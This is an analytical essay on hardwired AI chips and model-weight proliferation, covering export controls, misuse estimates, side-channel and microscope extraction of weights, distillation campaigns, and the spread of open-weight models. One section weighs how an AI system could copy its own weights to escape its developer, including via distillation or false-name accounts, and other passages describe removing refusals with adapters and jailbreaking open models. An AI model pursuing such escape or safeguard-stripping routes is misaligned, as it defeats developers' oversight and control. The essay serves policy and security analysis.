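Secret weights would still exist as files even if they were hardwired into chips. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that AI companies can protect their weights against the most capable states without crippling their own work, and they worry about employees who believe that everyone should have access to the technology. Hardwiring would not reduce these risks at the developer, and it would add similar ones at the chip designer, the mask maker and the factory. A developer could in theory delete its own copy once the masks existed, but it would then have no weights to correct or train further, and the factory could still make more chips from the masks.

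People can also use a chip over a network, as Taalas's first customers did. A single card could serve many people, because it takes about 0.03 seconds to write a 500-token answer and could write nearly three million of them a day, one after another. At roughly four characters per token, its output would be about half a megabit per second, which an ordinary home internet connection can carry. Export officials could therefore know where every chip is without knowing where its users are.

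The card's operator is still a control point in this case, but how well the control works depends on the operator. Strict rules for buyers achieve little if one buyer sells anonymous access to everyone else.

### The output of one card

The fourth premise, that fewer chips mean less harm, depends on how much work a single chip can do. At the speed that Taalas measured, one HC1 running all day would write about 1.47 billion tokens:

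17,000 tokens per second × 86,400 seconds = 1,468,800,000 tokens

That is around 1.1 billion English words. A 100-token message has about 75 words, roughly the length of a long social media post. A million of them come to 100 million tokens, which one card would generate in about 98 minutes. At The Kaitchup's cost estimate, the batch would cost 75 cents.

In practice the job would take longer, because 17,000 tokens per second is a laboratory speed and the chip also has to process a prompt for each message. Even at a tenth of that speed, the chip would finish in under 17 hours.

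Limiting hardwired chips would do little to prevent someone from misusing a small model to mass-produce text, because the misuser has other cheap ways to produce it. The same million messages would cost about $10 at The Kaitchup's price for Cerebras hardware. An Nvidia H200 generating 230 tokens per second would finish them in five days if it wrote one message at a time, and much sooner if it wrote many at once.

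### Copies of a large model

Counting chips is a more promising way to control large models, because each copy needs many chips. The table shows how many complete copies 1,000 chips would make. For two of the rows, the number of chips per copy is the model's total number of weights divided by the number that fit on one chip, which is eight billion for the HC1 and 20 billion for the planned HC2. The last row uses ordinary GPUs for comparison.

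| Model and hardware | Chips per copy | Complete copies from 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B on the HC1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| gpt-oss-120b on the Hardwired-Neurons design | 16 | 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 in Taalas's simulated system | 30 | 33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 at the HC1's density | 84 | 11 |
| Kimi K3 at the HC2's planned density | 140 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on eight-GPU servers | 8 | 125 |

Only the Llama and GPU rows describe hardware that exists. The Next Platform's own guess for DeepSeek-R1 is about 35 cards, which would give 28 copies. Paresh Kharya, Taalas's vice president of products, told The Next Platform that even a model with trillions of weights would need only a "few tens of chips". At 20 billion weights per chip, that is right for one trillion weights, which need 50 chips, but too low for Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, which need 140.

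Thieves would also need complete sets of chips to get 33 copies of DeepSeek-R1. Since the 30 chips in a set are all different, 1,000 taken at random from a warehouse would include more of some parts than of others. There would be 33 of each on average, but probably only about 22 of the scarcest part, which would limit the thieves to 22 working copies. A manufacturer could take advantage of this by storing and shipping one of the 30 parts separately. A skilled thief might run the missing part of a public model like DeepSeek-R1 on a GPU, but this wouldn't work if the weights were secret, because the thief wouldn't have the missing weights to load.

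However, one copy can serve many users. Taalas's simulated system produces 12,000 tokens per second, which would serve about 700 people reading at 17 tokens per second if the chips had enough memory for all their conversations. The 33 copies would together produce 396,000 tokens per second. At the speeds Yuan and Long give, 125 GPU servers with a hundred users each would produce 75,000. The GPUs would run nearly four times as many copies but, on these numbers, produce about a fifth as much text. They can also switch to another model, which a smuggler's customers may value more than speed.

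The number of copies matters most for harms that need a great deal of work from a capable model. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system needed 100 million tokens to break into one company's network. One 30-chip system could make about ten such attempts a day, and the 33 systems that 1,000 chips can form could make about 340. If the authorities recovered 900 of the 1,000 chips, the remaining 100 could run three copies, enough for about 31 attempts a day. The same reasoning applies to a government that wants to read the messages of a whole population. Reducing the number of chips is worthwhile because it reduces the harm roughly in proportion, but some harm remains as long as there are enough chips to run one copy.

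The number of copies of a model someone can run hardly matters for harms that need little computation. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, far fewer than training it. They add that some uses and users are much more dangerous than others, so impact depends less closely on computing power for running models than for training them.

A manufacturer may also make many chips. The Next Platform suggests that orders of a few hundred thousand to a few million could make sense. If a thousand chips went missing from an order of 300,000, the loss would be a third of one percent, and the manufacturer might not notice it.

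### Help with a pathogen

*AI baked into silicon* discusses two kinds of misuse. One is a person seeking help making a dangerous pathogen. The essay describes this as a fairly small concern because the most widespread chips will be the smallest and cheapest, and the models on them will be too weak to give meaningful help.

This seems right for the HC1, which holds a small model from 2024 with heavily rounded weights. The chip's speed can compensate for these limits only if the user can recognise the right answer. Sastry and colleagues note that many attempts by a small model, with some way of choosing the best, can match fewer attempts by a larger one, and an HC1 could write a thousand 500-token answers in half a minute. A programmer can run a piece of code to see if it works, but someone with no training in biology can't pick the one correct laboratory procedure out of a thousand.

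The same essay, however, predicts that the gap between what fits on a chip and what is useful will close quickly, partly through models whose weights can be only +1, 0 or −1. These models need less space and replace every multiplication with an addition or a subtraction. If the prediction is right, cheap chips won't stay weak, and the essay's main reason for not worrying about pathogens no longer holds.

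With a capable model, generating enough text is no obstacle. A person who asked 200 questions a day and got a 2,000-token reply to each would use 400,000 tokens a day, which a 30-chip system could generate in 33 seconds. One system could serve more than 2,500 such people, so limiting a buyer to a single system would not protect against that buyer.

The essay's argument about the number of people with access is stronger than its point about weak chips. If one person in a million would try to use a model to make a pathogen, three million downloads would reach about three such people, while a thousand hardwired systems, each with one owner, would have about a 0.1% chance of reaching even one. This estimate is too generous because it treats buyers as a random sample, when someone with a plan will look for a seller. It also ignores network access. But the difference is large enough that even considerable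 corrections would not eliminate it. Hendrycks and colleagues think that publicly releasing weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than their theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use them. Selling such a model only on chips would be much safer than publishing it, provided that the weights stayed secret. Keeping the chips in a data centre with a careful operator would be safer still.

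Other safeguards don't depend on chips. Hendrycks and colleagues mention companies that make DNA to order and can refuse requests for known pathogens. An attacker with a very good model would still have to get past these companies or find another source of material.

### Disinformation from cheap devices

Disinformation is the essay's greater concern, since even small models can probably manipulate people. In its scenario, someone buys a few thousand cheap devices, bypasses their safeguards and ends up with the equivalent of a data centre, perhaps a portable one.

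Whether this is realistic depends on the device. Three thousand HC1 cards could write 4.4 trillion tokens a day, or 44 billion short messages, more than five for every person on Earth. They would also draw 600 kilowatts and be far from portable. Li's laptop cartridge is closer to a cheap consumer product. At its upper estimate of 20 tokens per second, 3,000 cartridges would produce 60,000 tokens per second, less than four HC1 cards could. The laptops and cartridges would together need 21 to 36 kilowatts, and somebody would have to buy and run 3,000 laptops.

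So the worrying case is a handful of fast cards rather than thousands of cheap gadgets, and a limit on sales per customer would have to be extremely low to prevent it. One HC1 already produces more text than a campaign can use. The campaign still needs accounts that look genuine, a way past the platforms' spam filters, and readers who believe it, and none of these depends on the number of chips. A small model that anyone can download weakens the limit further.

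If such chips became common, a campaign run on a network of devices in ordinary homes would have no single operator to notice the pattern, whereas one that rents a commercial AI service leaves records with the company. Models that people run on their own computers already lack such an operator.

### A flaw that nobody can patch

The weights on a hardwired chip are permanent, so mistakes in them cannot be corrected. A prompt that gets past the safeguards of one HC1 will also work on every other HC1 in circulation with the same settings, and whoever finds it can post it online for other owners to use.

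The publisher of an open-weight model can release a corrected version for well-meaning users. The owner of a hardwired chip has fewer options, which are to put a filter in front of the chip or, if the design allows, to load an adapter that counteracts the flaw. These remedies can work in a data centre whose operator wants to prevent misuse, but someone misusing a chip at home would leave the filter out.

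Unlike a downloaded file, a chip can be recalled. The manufacturer knows how many it made and may know who bought them, and once every chip has been returned, no user has one. Nobody knows how many copies of a file exist, and a user who deletes one may have another. The possibility of a recall is hardware's clearest advantage when someone discovers a dangerous ability after release.

How much a recall achieves again depends on the kind of harm. If a manufacturer has sold a million devices and gets back 90% of them, which would be a good result, the remaining 100,000 have a tenth of the original capacity. A harm that needs huge amounts of computation becomes much harder, but anyone who needs only one answer can still get it from any of the remaining devices. The owners who ignore a recall are also likely to include those who bought the device because of the flaw. A recall works much better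 for chips on lease in a few data centres, where the manufacturer can collect them itself.

Replacing the chips would also be slow and expensive. By Taalas's own estimate, replacement chips with corrected weights would take two months, and new masks for a large model could cost tens of millions of dollars. That expense gives a company a strong reason to judge a flaw tolerable. Makers of consumer devices might even have a commercial reason to leave old chips in use, since the essay expects them to use the fixed model to sell customers a new device the following year. Many old devices would end up in drawers or on the second-hand market, still working.

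All this makes testing before manufacture more important, but *AI baked into silicon* says current safety tests are far from comprehensive. Fixed weights do at least keep test results valid for longer. The developer of a closed service can replace the model the week after an outside evaluation, but a test of one digital chip applies to every chip from the same masks for as long as they work, except for any differences in adapters or other settings.

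### An AI system that copies its own weights

Some people think fixed circuits could also improve safety by preventing an AI system from sending its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control and continuing to run there. Such an escape is conceivable on a GPU server, because the weights are a file on the machine, and an AI agent with enough access could read and transmit it. A hardwired chip holds the weights in its circuits, and if the designers provide no way to read them out, no software on the server can send them anywhere. On this view, a company that ran its models only on such chips would nearly eliminate the risk.

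The objection is that this closes only one route. The original weights are still on the developer's computers, where staff use them to test the model and train the next one, probably with the help of AI agents. An agent that broke into those computers would find the weights. A system might also use distillation to pass on much of what it can do without passing on its weights. And it might not need a copy at all if it could get an account under a false name on a service that runs the same chips.

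So "almost zero" is too strong, but hardwired chips would still help. Every data centre that serves a model on GPUs needs a copy of its weights, often including centres that belong to other companies. If the serving machines used hardwired chips, the developer could keep the weights file in a few well-guarded places. This would also protect the file from human thieves who broke into a serving machine.

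### Fixed hardware for much larger models

Wright and colleagues discuss the safety of fixed hardware at far greater scale. They are applied physicists and say they aren't experts on AI safety and don't know the answers, but they see several advantages. A device with mostly fixed weights would be hard to tamper with and would learn little during its lifetime. It also couldn't pool its experience with other devices, as digital models can when thousands of copies study different data and average the changes to their weights. Most learning would happen between hardware generations, when people could decide which lessons from the old devices to use and test the new model before manufacture. This might make AI development easier to regulate.

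They also expect problems that chips like the HC1 don't have. Because every device would differ slightly, a test of one wouldn't fully apply to another. Cosmic radiation and repeated heating and cooling would damage the material over the years and could change how the model behaved. Engineers couldn't easily correct these changes with further training, so owners would need something like regular car inspections, but nobody yet knows which faults to look for. An error that would only annoy a chatbot user could be devastating in a machine that acts in the physical world.

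Their energy estimates also pose a problem for control by counting chips. They roughly calculate that a device with a million times as many weights as today's trillion-weight models might use a hundredth of the energy per run, and that somewhat smaller devices might be portable. If anyone built one, a very capable model would no longer need 30 chips or a server rack. *AI baked into silicon* relies on cheap, widespread hardware being weak, and the table of copies relies on large models needing many parts. Neither assumption would hold for a portable device that contained a whole frontier model, and a single missing device would be enough for a harm that needs only one copy of the model.

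## Getting a model out of a chip, or changing it: laboratory evidence

Selling a model only on chips limits its spread until someone extracts the weights. The chip's owner could try to read them from the circuits with a microscope, or infer them from the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions. The owner could also use distillation, which trains another model to imitate the original's answers without extracting its weights. An owner who only wants to change the model's behavior may be able to load an adapter instead.

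Nobody needs to attack the HC1, because its model is free to download. The evidence therefore comes from cost estimates, laboratory attacks on other kinds of chip, and large campaigns against closed services.

### Reading the circuits

Hardwired weights have a physical form, so a well-equipped laboratory can look at them. Specialists already reconstruct circuits from electron microscope images of a chip's layers. Li estimates that doing this to a hardwired chip made on a 28 nm process would cost over $50,000 and take experts three to six months.

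Li compares this with copying the weights of a model that runs on a GPU, but the paper gives three different costs for copying: $2,000 in the abstract, $1,000 in a chart, and, in the detailed comparison, no equipment costs and less than an hour of work for an intermediate programmer. The claimed advantage of hardwiring also varies, from 25 times the cost in one passage to between 50 and 500 times in another. The lowest copying cost is probably the most realistic, since someone with access to the file only has to copy it.

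The $50,000 estimate is uncertain. Li estimates that the equipment costs $500,000 to $2 million to buy, or $5,000 to $10,000 a day to use in a rented laboratory. At those rates, $50,000 pays for five to ten days, while ninety days would cost $450,000 to $900,000. For $50,000 to be enough, the experts would have to do nearly all their work outside the laboratory, and their salaries would be extra. Li cites a 2011 paper on reverse engineering for the cost and didn't take a chip apart to check these figures.

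An HC1 would probably be harder to read than a 28 nm chip because its features are much finer. But the methods that make hardwired chips cheaper to produce might also help an attacker. Taalas and the Hardwired-Neurons design both confine the differences between models to a few layers, so someone who already knew the rest of the design could ignore most of the chip. Large models would take more work, since copying all of DeepSeek-R1 from Taalas's simulated system would mean reading 30 different chips.

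A successful attacker has an ordinary weight file that anyone can copy for free, however much the first copy cost. A $50,000 attack spread over three million downloads costs less than two cents per copy, and a $2 million attack costs about 67 cents.

Li considers the barrier a practical deterrent for models that cost $500,000 to $5 million to train, and recommends further protection for those that cost more than $50 million. This assessment makes sense for a commercial pirate, who would compare the cost of extraction with the cost of training a similar model. It is less reassuring for an intelligence agency or a group that wants to publish a dangerous model and doesn't expect to make money from it.

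### Inferring weights from power use and emissions

A processor's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it is handling. Engineers call these signals side channels. Since the 1990s, researchers have used them to recover secret keys from smart cards. They measure the signals many times while the card works, then look for the key that best explains the variation. They can use the same statistical method on a neural network, looking for its weights instead of a key.

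In *BarraCUDA* (2023), Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to recover weights from a GPU this way. Their main target was the Jetson Nano, a small Nvidia board for devices such as cameras and robots. The board ran EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition model with several million weights, and they recovered 9,564 parameters from its first two layers. Collecting the measurements took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two. Each weight then took about six minutes of computing.

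At that rate, one machine would need 40 days to extract 9,564 weights. Extracting eight billion would take one machine about 91,000 years, or 10,000 machines about nine years. Horvath and colleagues write that extracting even all of EfficientNet-B0 was beyond their means, but within reach of a well-funded company or state. They also expected deeper layers to need no more measurements than the first ones.

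Their methods have since become much more efficient. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the specialised matrix circuits that modern GPUs use for most AI work. They recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a newer Jetson board. Each weight typically took 100,000 to 300,000 measurements, compared with millions in *BarraCUDA*, because they modelled the power use of a group of parallel calculations instead of a single one.

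They also tested a language model, Llama 3.2 1B, running on an ordinary gaming card. An antenna picked up the card's emissions from a metre away, through a sheet of glass. After two million recordings, the researchers tried to identify single weights from about 5,100 possible values, assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights. In the three examples they report, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They describe this as evidence that information leaks at a distance, but say exploiting it isn't practical yet.

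*ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on *BarraCUDA*'s optimistic claim about deeper layers. The study, which shares some authors with the earlier two, simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements. Even so, 150,000 measurements weren't enough to recover every weight of an image classifier with 550,000 weights. In the same kind of simulation, fewer than ten measurements were enough to recover the key of AES, a standard encryption method.

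Part of the difference arises because an image classifier discards detail as it works towards an answer. The numbers in its later layers therefore vary less, which gives an attacker less to compare. Rounding can also make two slightly different weights produce exactly the same result when a chip adds a small product to a large running total, so an attacker cannot distinguish the weights by measuring that result.

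However, an attacker may not need an exact copy. With only 5,000 perfect measurements, Qaiss and colleagues built a version of the small classifier that was about as accurate as the original. VGG-11, an older image model with 9.7 million weights in 11 layers, took 20,000 measurements. ResNet-18 has slightly more weights, 11 million, but 21 layers, and 200,000 measurements and more than $5,000 of computing were not enough to recover it fully. The number of measurements needed seems to grow exponentially with the number of layers and to depend much less on the number of weights.

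Noise makes extracting weights far harder. Qaiss and colleagues matched their simulated noise to the *BarraCUDA* experiment, which had used random weights, then attacked a trained EfficientNet-B0. With about 12 million measurements, they recovered 34% of the weights in the first layer and under 2% in the second. They conclude that better equipment and more measurements are unlikely to be enough to extract a full model, and that attackers would need new techniques.

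The largest model that anyone reconstructed in these experiments, even approximately and without noise, is therefore about 800 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B and nearly 300,000 times smaller than Kimi K3. Work on other commercial AI chips has had more limited aims. *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) extracted a model's layer settings, but not its weights, from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for devices. Those settings are useful to an attacker because *BarraCUDA* and the simulations both assume that the attacker knows the architecture.

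None of these experiments used a hardwired chip, and it is unclear whether one would be easier to attack. Its weights never change, so an owner can repeat the same measurement for as long as the chip works, which Li acknowledges as a weakness. A 3-bit weight has only eight possible values, while the attack on the Jetson Nano involved choosing among about 35,000. Whole-number arithmetic might also avoid some of the rounding problems, but Qaiss and colleagues left that for future work.

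The HC1's speed probably makes it harder for an attacker to pick out the signal from a single weight. The chip finishes a token in about 59 microseconds with a great many circuits active at once, so each weight's signal would be a tiny part of the total. Designers can also add protection. Li estimates that randomly varying timing and power would cost $2 to $5 per chip, and that stronger measures would add 10 to 20% to its area and power use. For a model with billions of weights, reading the circuits currently looks like the more realistic way to get a full copy.

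### Imitating the model from its answers

Distillation requires no microscope or antenna. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a large scale. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than 700 per account. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place, and one reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time.

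The campaigns have grown since then. According to Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026), Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges in September and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. These claims are Anthropic's own, and it competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI has made a similar complaint. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest answers.

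The table estimates how long a chip as fast as the HC1, which produces 1.47 billion tokens a day, would take to produce as much text. Anthropic's February report counts exchanges rather than tokens, so the estimates assume that an answer averages 2,000 tokens. They leave out the time needed to process the questions.

| Campaign, as reported by Anthropic | Exchanges | Tokens in the answers | Time on one chip |
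|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 0.3 billion | 5 hours |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 6.8 billion | 5 days |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 26 billion | 18 days |
| All three | 16 million | 32 billion | 22 days |
| Alibaba | 151 million | 302 billion | 206 days |

If the answers averaged 500 tokens, the three campaigns in the February report would together take five days. At 10,000 tokens each, which is possible for long programming tasks, they would take 109 days. At The Kaitchup's cost estimate for the HC1, the 32 billion tokens would cost about $240. A model worth distilling would probably need more than one chip, but this wouldn't change the time much. Taalas's simulated 30-chip system for DeepSeek-R1 would generate 32 billion tokens in 31 days.

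A closed service can make such a campaign much harder. Anthropic looks for large volumes of similar requests, coordinated accounts and prompts focused on a few valuable skills. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. If that held for all 16 million exchanges, the distillers would have kept between 160,000 and 1.6 million.

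A private owner of a chip has no account that can be suspended, and nobody else sees their questions. They can run the chip day and night, limited only by the speed of the hardware. A manufacturer could build in a slower limit, but that would sacrifice speed, the chip's main selling point. The owner might also see more than a customer of a service does. According to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to reconstruct the reasoning that Claude writes before an answer. A service can withhold that text, while an ordinary chip would generate it on the owner's machine. Li's cartridge would reveal even more, because it sends the laptop the intermediate results from every layer and a score for each possible next token.

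Imitation doesn't produce an exact copy, because the new model has different weights and learns from a sample of answers. It may miss abilities that the sample didn't cover and make mistakes that the original would not. Training it also takes general-purpose chips, and Anthropic argues that export controls on chips therefore limit distillation as well as ordinary training. The training usually starts from an existing model. For comparison, Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 500 times the 32 billion in the table.

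A partial imitation is enough for some kinds of misuse. The campaigns concentrated on skills such as programming, reasoning and the use of software tools, and someone misusing the imitation may need only one of these. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Refusals by the model on the chip would make it harder to collect dangerous answers directly, but an imitation can learn skills useful for an attack from harmless programming exercises.

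An attacker can combine distillation with partial extraction. Qaiss and colleagues kept the early layers they had recovered from their image models and retrained the rest. The more layers they had recovered, the less training data they needed to match the original's accuracy. Nobody in these studies tried this with a language model, but the result suggests that a chip could lose some of its protection well before an attacker recovers all its weights.

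### Adapters and other ways to change a model

The owner of a hardwired model can't fine-tune it in the usual way, by overwriting its weights, because they are fixed. The HC1's adapters can change the chip's output without changing those weights. Fine-tuning studies have found that a small amount of further training, even of an adapter alone, can remove many of a model's trained refusals while leaving most of its abilities intact. Someone could therefore misuse the model by using an adapter to weaken its safeguards, even though an adapter can't put an entirely different model on the chip.

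Such an adapter is easier for an owner to make if the model's weights are public. For the HC1, someone could train one on a GPU using the downloadable version of Llama, then load it onto the chip. The chip's heavy rounding might make the adapter less effective, but probably wouldn't stop it working. If the weights were secret, the owner couldn't use ordinary training, which needs them to calculate each adjustment. Some methods need only the model's outputs, but they are much less efficient.

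A manufacturer could leave out support for adapters, but then customers couldn't adapt the model to their own work, and the manufacturer would lose its cheapest way to correct a flaw. A better compromise might be a chip that accepts only adapters with the manufacturer's digital signature, much as many phones accept only approved system software. The manufacturer could then test each adapter and refuse some. Bajic presents adapters as a source of flexibility and doesn't mention such a check. In a data centre, the operator can control which adapters customers load, whatever the chip allows.

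Some designs would let owners change much more. Li suggests a hybrid chip that hardwires 60 to 70% of the weights and keeps the rest in writable memory, so that companies could update or fine-tune the model. The chip would stay useful for longer, but unless it checked updates, an owner could rewrite about a third of the model. Even with Li's fully hardwired cartridge, the laptop chooses each next token, so the laptop's owner could influence the answers somewhat without any adapter.

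Adapters are also easier to steal than whole models. *Kraken* points out that many companies take an open-weight model and put their own work into an adapter, so a thief needs only the adapter. At *BarraCUDA*'s rate of six minutes per number, extracting the 131,000 numbers in an adapter for one of Llama's grids would take one machine about a year and a half, assuming the attacker could get good enough measurements. That is slow, and a model usually has adapters for many grids, but it is far less than the 91,000 years for the whole model.

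### Encrypted weights on a secure processor

A developer can put a secret model in customers' hands without hardwiring it, by encrypting the weight file and supplying a processor that decrypts it internally. The processor first proves to the developer's server that it is genuine and is running approved software. The server then sends the key, and the processor uses the weights in protected memory without giving its owner a way to read them out. Banks already use devices that handle secret keys on the same principle. The research organisation RAND lists hardware-based encryption among security controls for model weights.

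This has advantages over a hardwired chip. The developer can replace a flawed model by sending a new encrypted file, without making new masks or waiting two months. It can also stop issuing keys to a customer who breaks the rules, and approved software could limit the number of requests or reject unsigned adapters. The same hardware can run later models, but it would be slower than the HC1 because it has to fetch the weights from memory.

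Researchers have repeatedly broken the protections of commercial secure processors, both through software flaws and through physical access to the hardware.

Such a failure could expose the whole model at once. To decrypt the file, an attacker needs to recover only a key of perhaps 256 bits, rather than the billions of separate weights in a hardwired chip. The AES comparison by Qaiss and colleagues suggests that side-channel attacks are much better suited to recovering keys than weights, although makers of secure processors design against such attacks. Giving each customer a different key would limit the damage only until someone published a decrypted file. Encryption also doesn't prevent attacks on the arithmetic itself, because the processor has to decrypt the weights before multiplying by them.

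Neither approach stops an owner from collecting answers, unless the secure processor's software limits how many it gives. RAND also recommends storing weights on secure servers rather than local devices, and restricting who can enter the server rooms. A company could follow that advice with either kind of hardware in its own data centre, but not if it sold the hardware to the public.

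## What happened after model weights were published

People have copied, altered and misused downloadable weights since 2023, and this history is a baseline for judging how much difference a hardwired chip would make.

### The LLaMA leak

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. Researchers at universities, public bodies and companies could apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March, someone posted a link to a BitTorrent copy on the message board 4chan. Another user proposed adding the link to Meta's own page on the code-sharing site GitHub. The four models had about 117 billion weights in total, or roughly 235 gigabytes at two bytes each, which would take about half an hour to download over a one-gigabit connection.

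Meta sent copyright notices to GitHub and Hugging Face, and some copies and a popular download script disappeared. BitTorrent has no central server, so the notices could not remove the copies that people already had. On 10 March a programmer released llama.cpp, which could run the smallest model on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of that model they had spent less than $600 fine-tuning to follow instructions. In June, two US senators wrote to Meta with questions about the leak. In July, Meta offered the next version, Llama 2, for general download.

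Meta had tried to control the weights by choosing who received them, and this failed as soon as one copy got out. Hardwired chips would have limited the leak. The largest LLaMA model would have needed nine chips at the HC1's density, and a researcher who wanted to share it could have given away one set or let strangers use it over a network, but nobody could have copied that set in half an hour.

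### Downloads and modified copies

Current figures for the spread of open-weight models are large but hard to interpret. Casper and colleagues report three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b, based on data from Hugging Face, which counts file requests rather than people. The count may include many downloads of the same model by one company's servers, and it misses copies that people share privately. Özcan and colleagues found more than 200,000 text-generation models on the site in July 2025. Five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

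Many of these entries are altered versions of a few original models. NTIA lists several ways to alter a model, and some, such as rounding the weights or merging two models, need no new training data. Casper and colleagues say people have fine-tuned thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards, and they link to Hugging Face searches for "uncensored" and "abliterated" as evidence. Hobbyists use "abliterated" to describe a model that someone has edited to remove its refusals.

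They don't estimate what share of all models this is. If "thousands" means between 2,000 and 10,000, it would be 1 to 5% of the July 2025 total. That range is very rough because a search by name misses unlabeled versions and can count one modification several times if people uploaded it in different file sizes. The share also matters less than it would for a physical product, since one good uncensored copy can supply everyone who wants it.

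Misusers often don't need a modified copy. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but government testers have had similar experiences with other open models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, the testers simply asked again.

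Where refusals do get in the way, one determined person can afford to remove them. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives a cost of about $1,200 for GLM-5.3, and a report from the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost at a few thousand dollars in computing.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If the best open-weight models are always some months behind the best closed ones, defenders have those months to prepare for each new ability. UK AISI measured this gap for hacking. It gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. It then matched open-weight models with closed models that had similar results and compared their release dates.

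The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes similar comparisons across a wider range of abilities. The table includes its findings for DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) and for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, from an assessment completed in July 2026. The two oldest estimates draw on work by others, including the research group Epoch AI.

| Source | What it compared | Lag of open models |
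|---|---|---|
| Özcan and colleagues, citing Epoch AI's 2024 report | Various tasks | 5 to 22 months |
| Casper and colleagues, citing earlier estimates | General ability | 6 to 12 months |
| UK AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
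| UK AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |

The gap in hacking ability seems to have narrowed, and in CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 it is shorter than the gap in general ability. UK AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimate open models, because the testers didn't spend time getting the best performance out of them. But the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good score doesn't mean a model could break into a well-run company.

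An average lag in months can also hide sudden jumps. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find a way to exploit a software flaw and build the whole attack by itself. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. UK AISI warned that its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag did not predict whether open models would make the same jump.

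At first it looked as if open-weight models would take a while to catch up with closed ones. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, from July, used ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. Kimi K3 never got as far as taking control of the program, while the most capable closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the entire attack in one of its ten attempts.

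Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 only weeks later, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. In Anthropic's tests, which Vonk summarises, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be chance, so on this test the open model had roughly caught up in under five months. On a harder set of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%.

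Anthropic has a commercial reason to stress the danger of a free competitor, but CAISI, which has no such reason, also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Irregular, a security research firm, tested the model on 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though it still trailed the leading models.

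### What it takes to run them

US export rules exempt published model weights, which leaves only the chips to control through trade. How well chip controls work depends mostly on the size of the model.

The largest open models still need expensive machines. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights (Sivesind, 2026, *Alert*). At 4 bits each, they take up 372 gigabytes, so storing them would require twelve gaming cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each, not counting the memory needed for a conversation. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, would need 49 such cards. It is too large for a server with eight Nvidia H200s, which have about 1.13 terabytes of memory combined. It would need four 512-gigabyte Apple desktops, twice as many as the compressed Kimi K2.

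Few people can buy such equipment, but many can rent it. UK AISI calculated that one long attempt at its simulated network attack, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' list prices. Someone who pays by the token doesn't have to get a restricted chip past customs, so the control point moves from the sale of the chip to the hosting service. When weights are public, there may be many such services in many countries, and a customer refused by one can try another.

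Controlling chips does very little to restrict small models, which run on gaming cards that shops have sold by the million. Small models also keep improving. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that a single high-end gaming card could run models as good as the world's best from six to twelve months earlier. That estimate relied on standard tests, which tend to overstate small models' abilities. A model may answer exam questions well and still fail at a task with hundreds of steps, such as breaking into a network.

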